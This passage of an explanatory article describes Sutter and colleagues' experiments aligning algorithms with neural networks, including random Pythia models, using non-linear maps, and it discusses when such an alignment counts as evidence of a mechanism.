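This existence proof is not a corollary of universal approximation. It relies on there being more real numbers than inputs, and involves no error tolerance, compact set or family of approximating networks. The map need not be continuous, so a universal approximation theorem for continuous functions would not establish that it exists. For a finite set of swaps, an ordinary network could fit the required values exactly, but the exact-fit theorem does not guarantee that the network is reversible.

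### Aligning algorithms with random networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. They started with the matching task, using small networks with 16-unit hidden layers, and compared linear alignment maps with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks. In trained networks, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. But non-linear maps were close to perfectly accurate at every layer.

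The most complex maps even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't give the right answers. Without a swap, applying the map and then reversing it leaves the hidden state unchanged, so their answers stay wrong. But after a swap, the map can put the network in a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

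For one algorithm, whose only variable was a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small, since the hidden states do seem to identify that object. Training can fail to find a perfect map even when one exists, just as it can fail to find a perfect network.

The second task used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size.

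The maps worked on new test texts that used the same names as the training texts, but their accuracy was low when the two sets had no names in common.

### When an alignment is evidence

An alignment between a network and an algorithm is evidence that the network uses the algorithm only if the alignment would be less likely to exist when the network doesn't use it. If a perfect alignment exists for every network that does the task, learning that one exists leaves the odds unchanged, just as the outputs did for He and colleagues' pair.

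Limiting the maps changes this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are two possible answers, and any map chosen without regard to the results has probability ½ of getting each swap right, independently. If a family contains at most 2ᵇ maps, the probability that any of them gets all n swaps right is at most 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120 free angles. At 16 bits each, b is 1,920, so it is very unlikely that any rotation would get 2,000 out of 2,000 swaps right by luck. If the family of maps is unlimited, so is b, and no number of successes is surprising. Choosing which of 14 attention heads to include, as He and colleagues did in one experiment, takes only 14 bits.

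A test on new data also removes the advantage of choosing among many maps, because the map is fixed before the test. But it doesn't show whether the network or the map carries out the algorithm. The random Pythia models passed such a test, presumably because their hidden states preserved the text and the map had learned to work out the order of the names. Changing the names is a harder test, since a map that depends on particular names will fail it. But a failure may be specific to that map, and a different one might transfer. Running the same procedure on a random network gives a useful comparison, because any accuracy there cannot come from something the network has learned.

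Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Linear maps can miss real mechanisms, since Róbert Csordás and colleagues have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, but very flexible maps find mechanisms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model favour the linear map. The model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start and so did not show when learning began. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot justify the inference formally.
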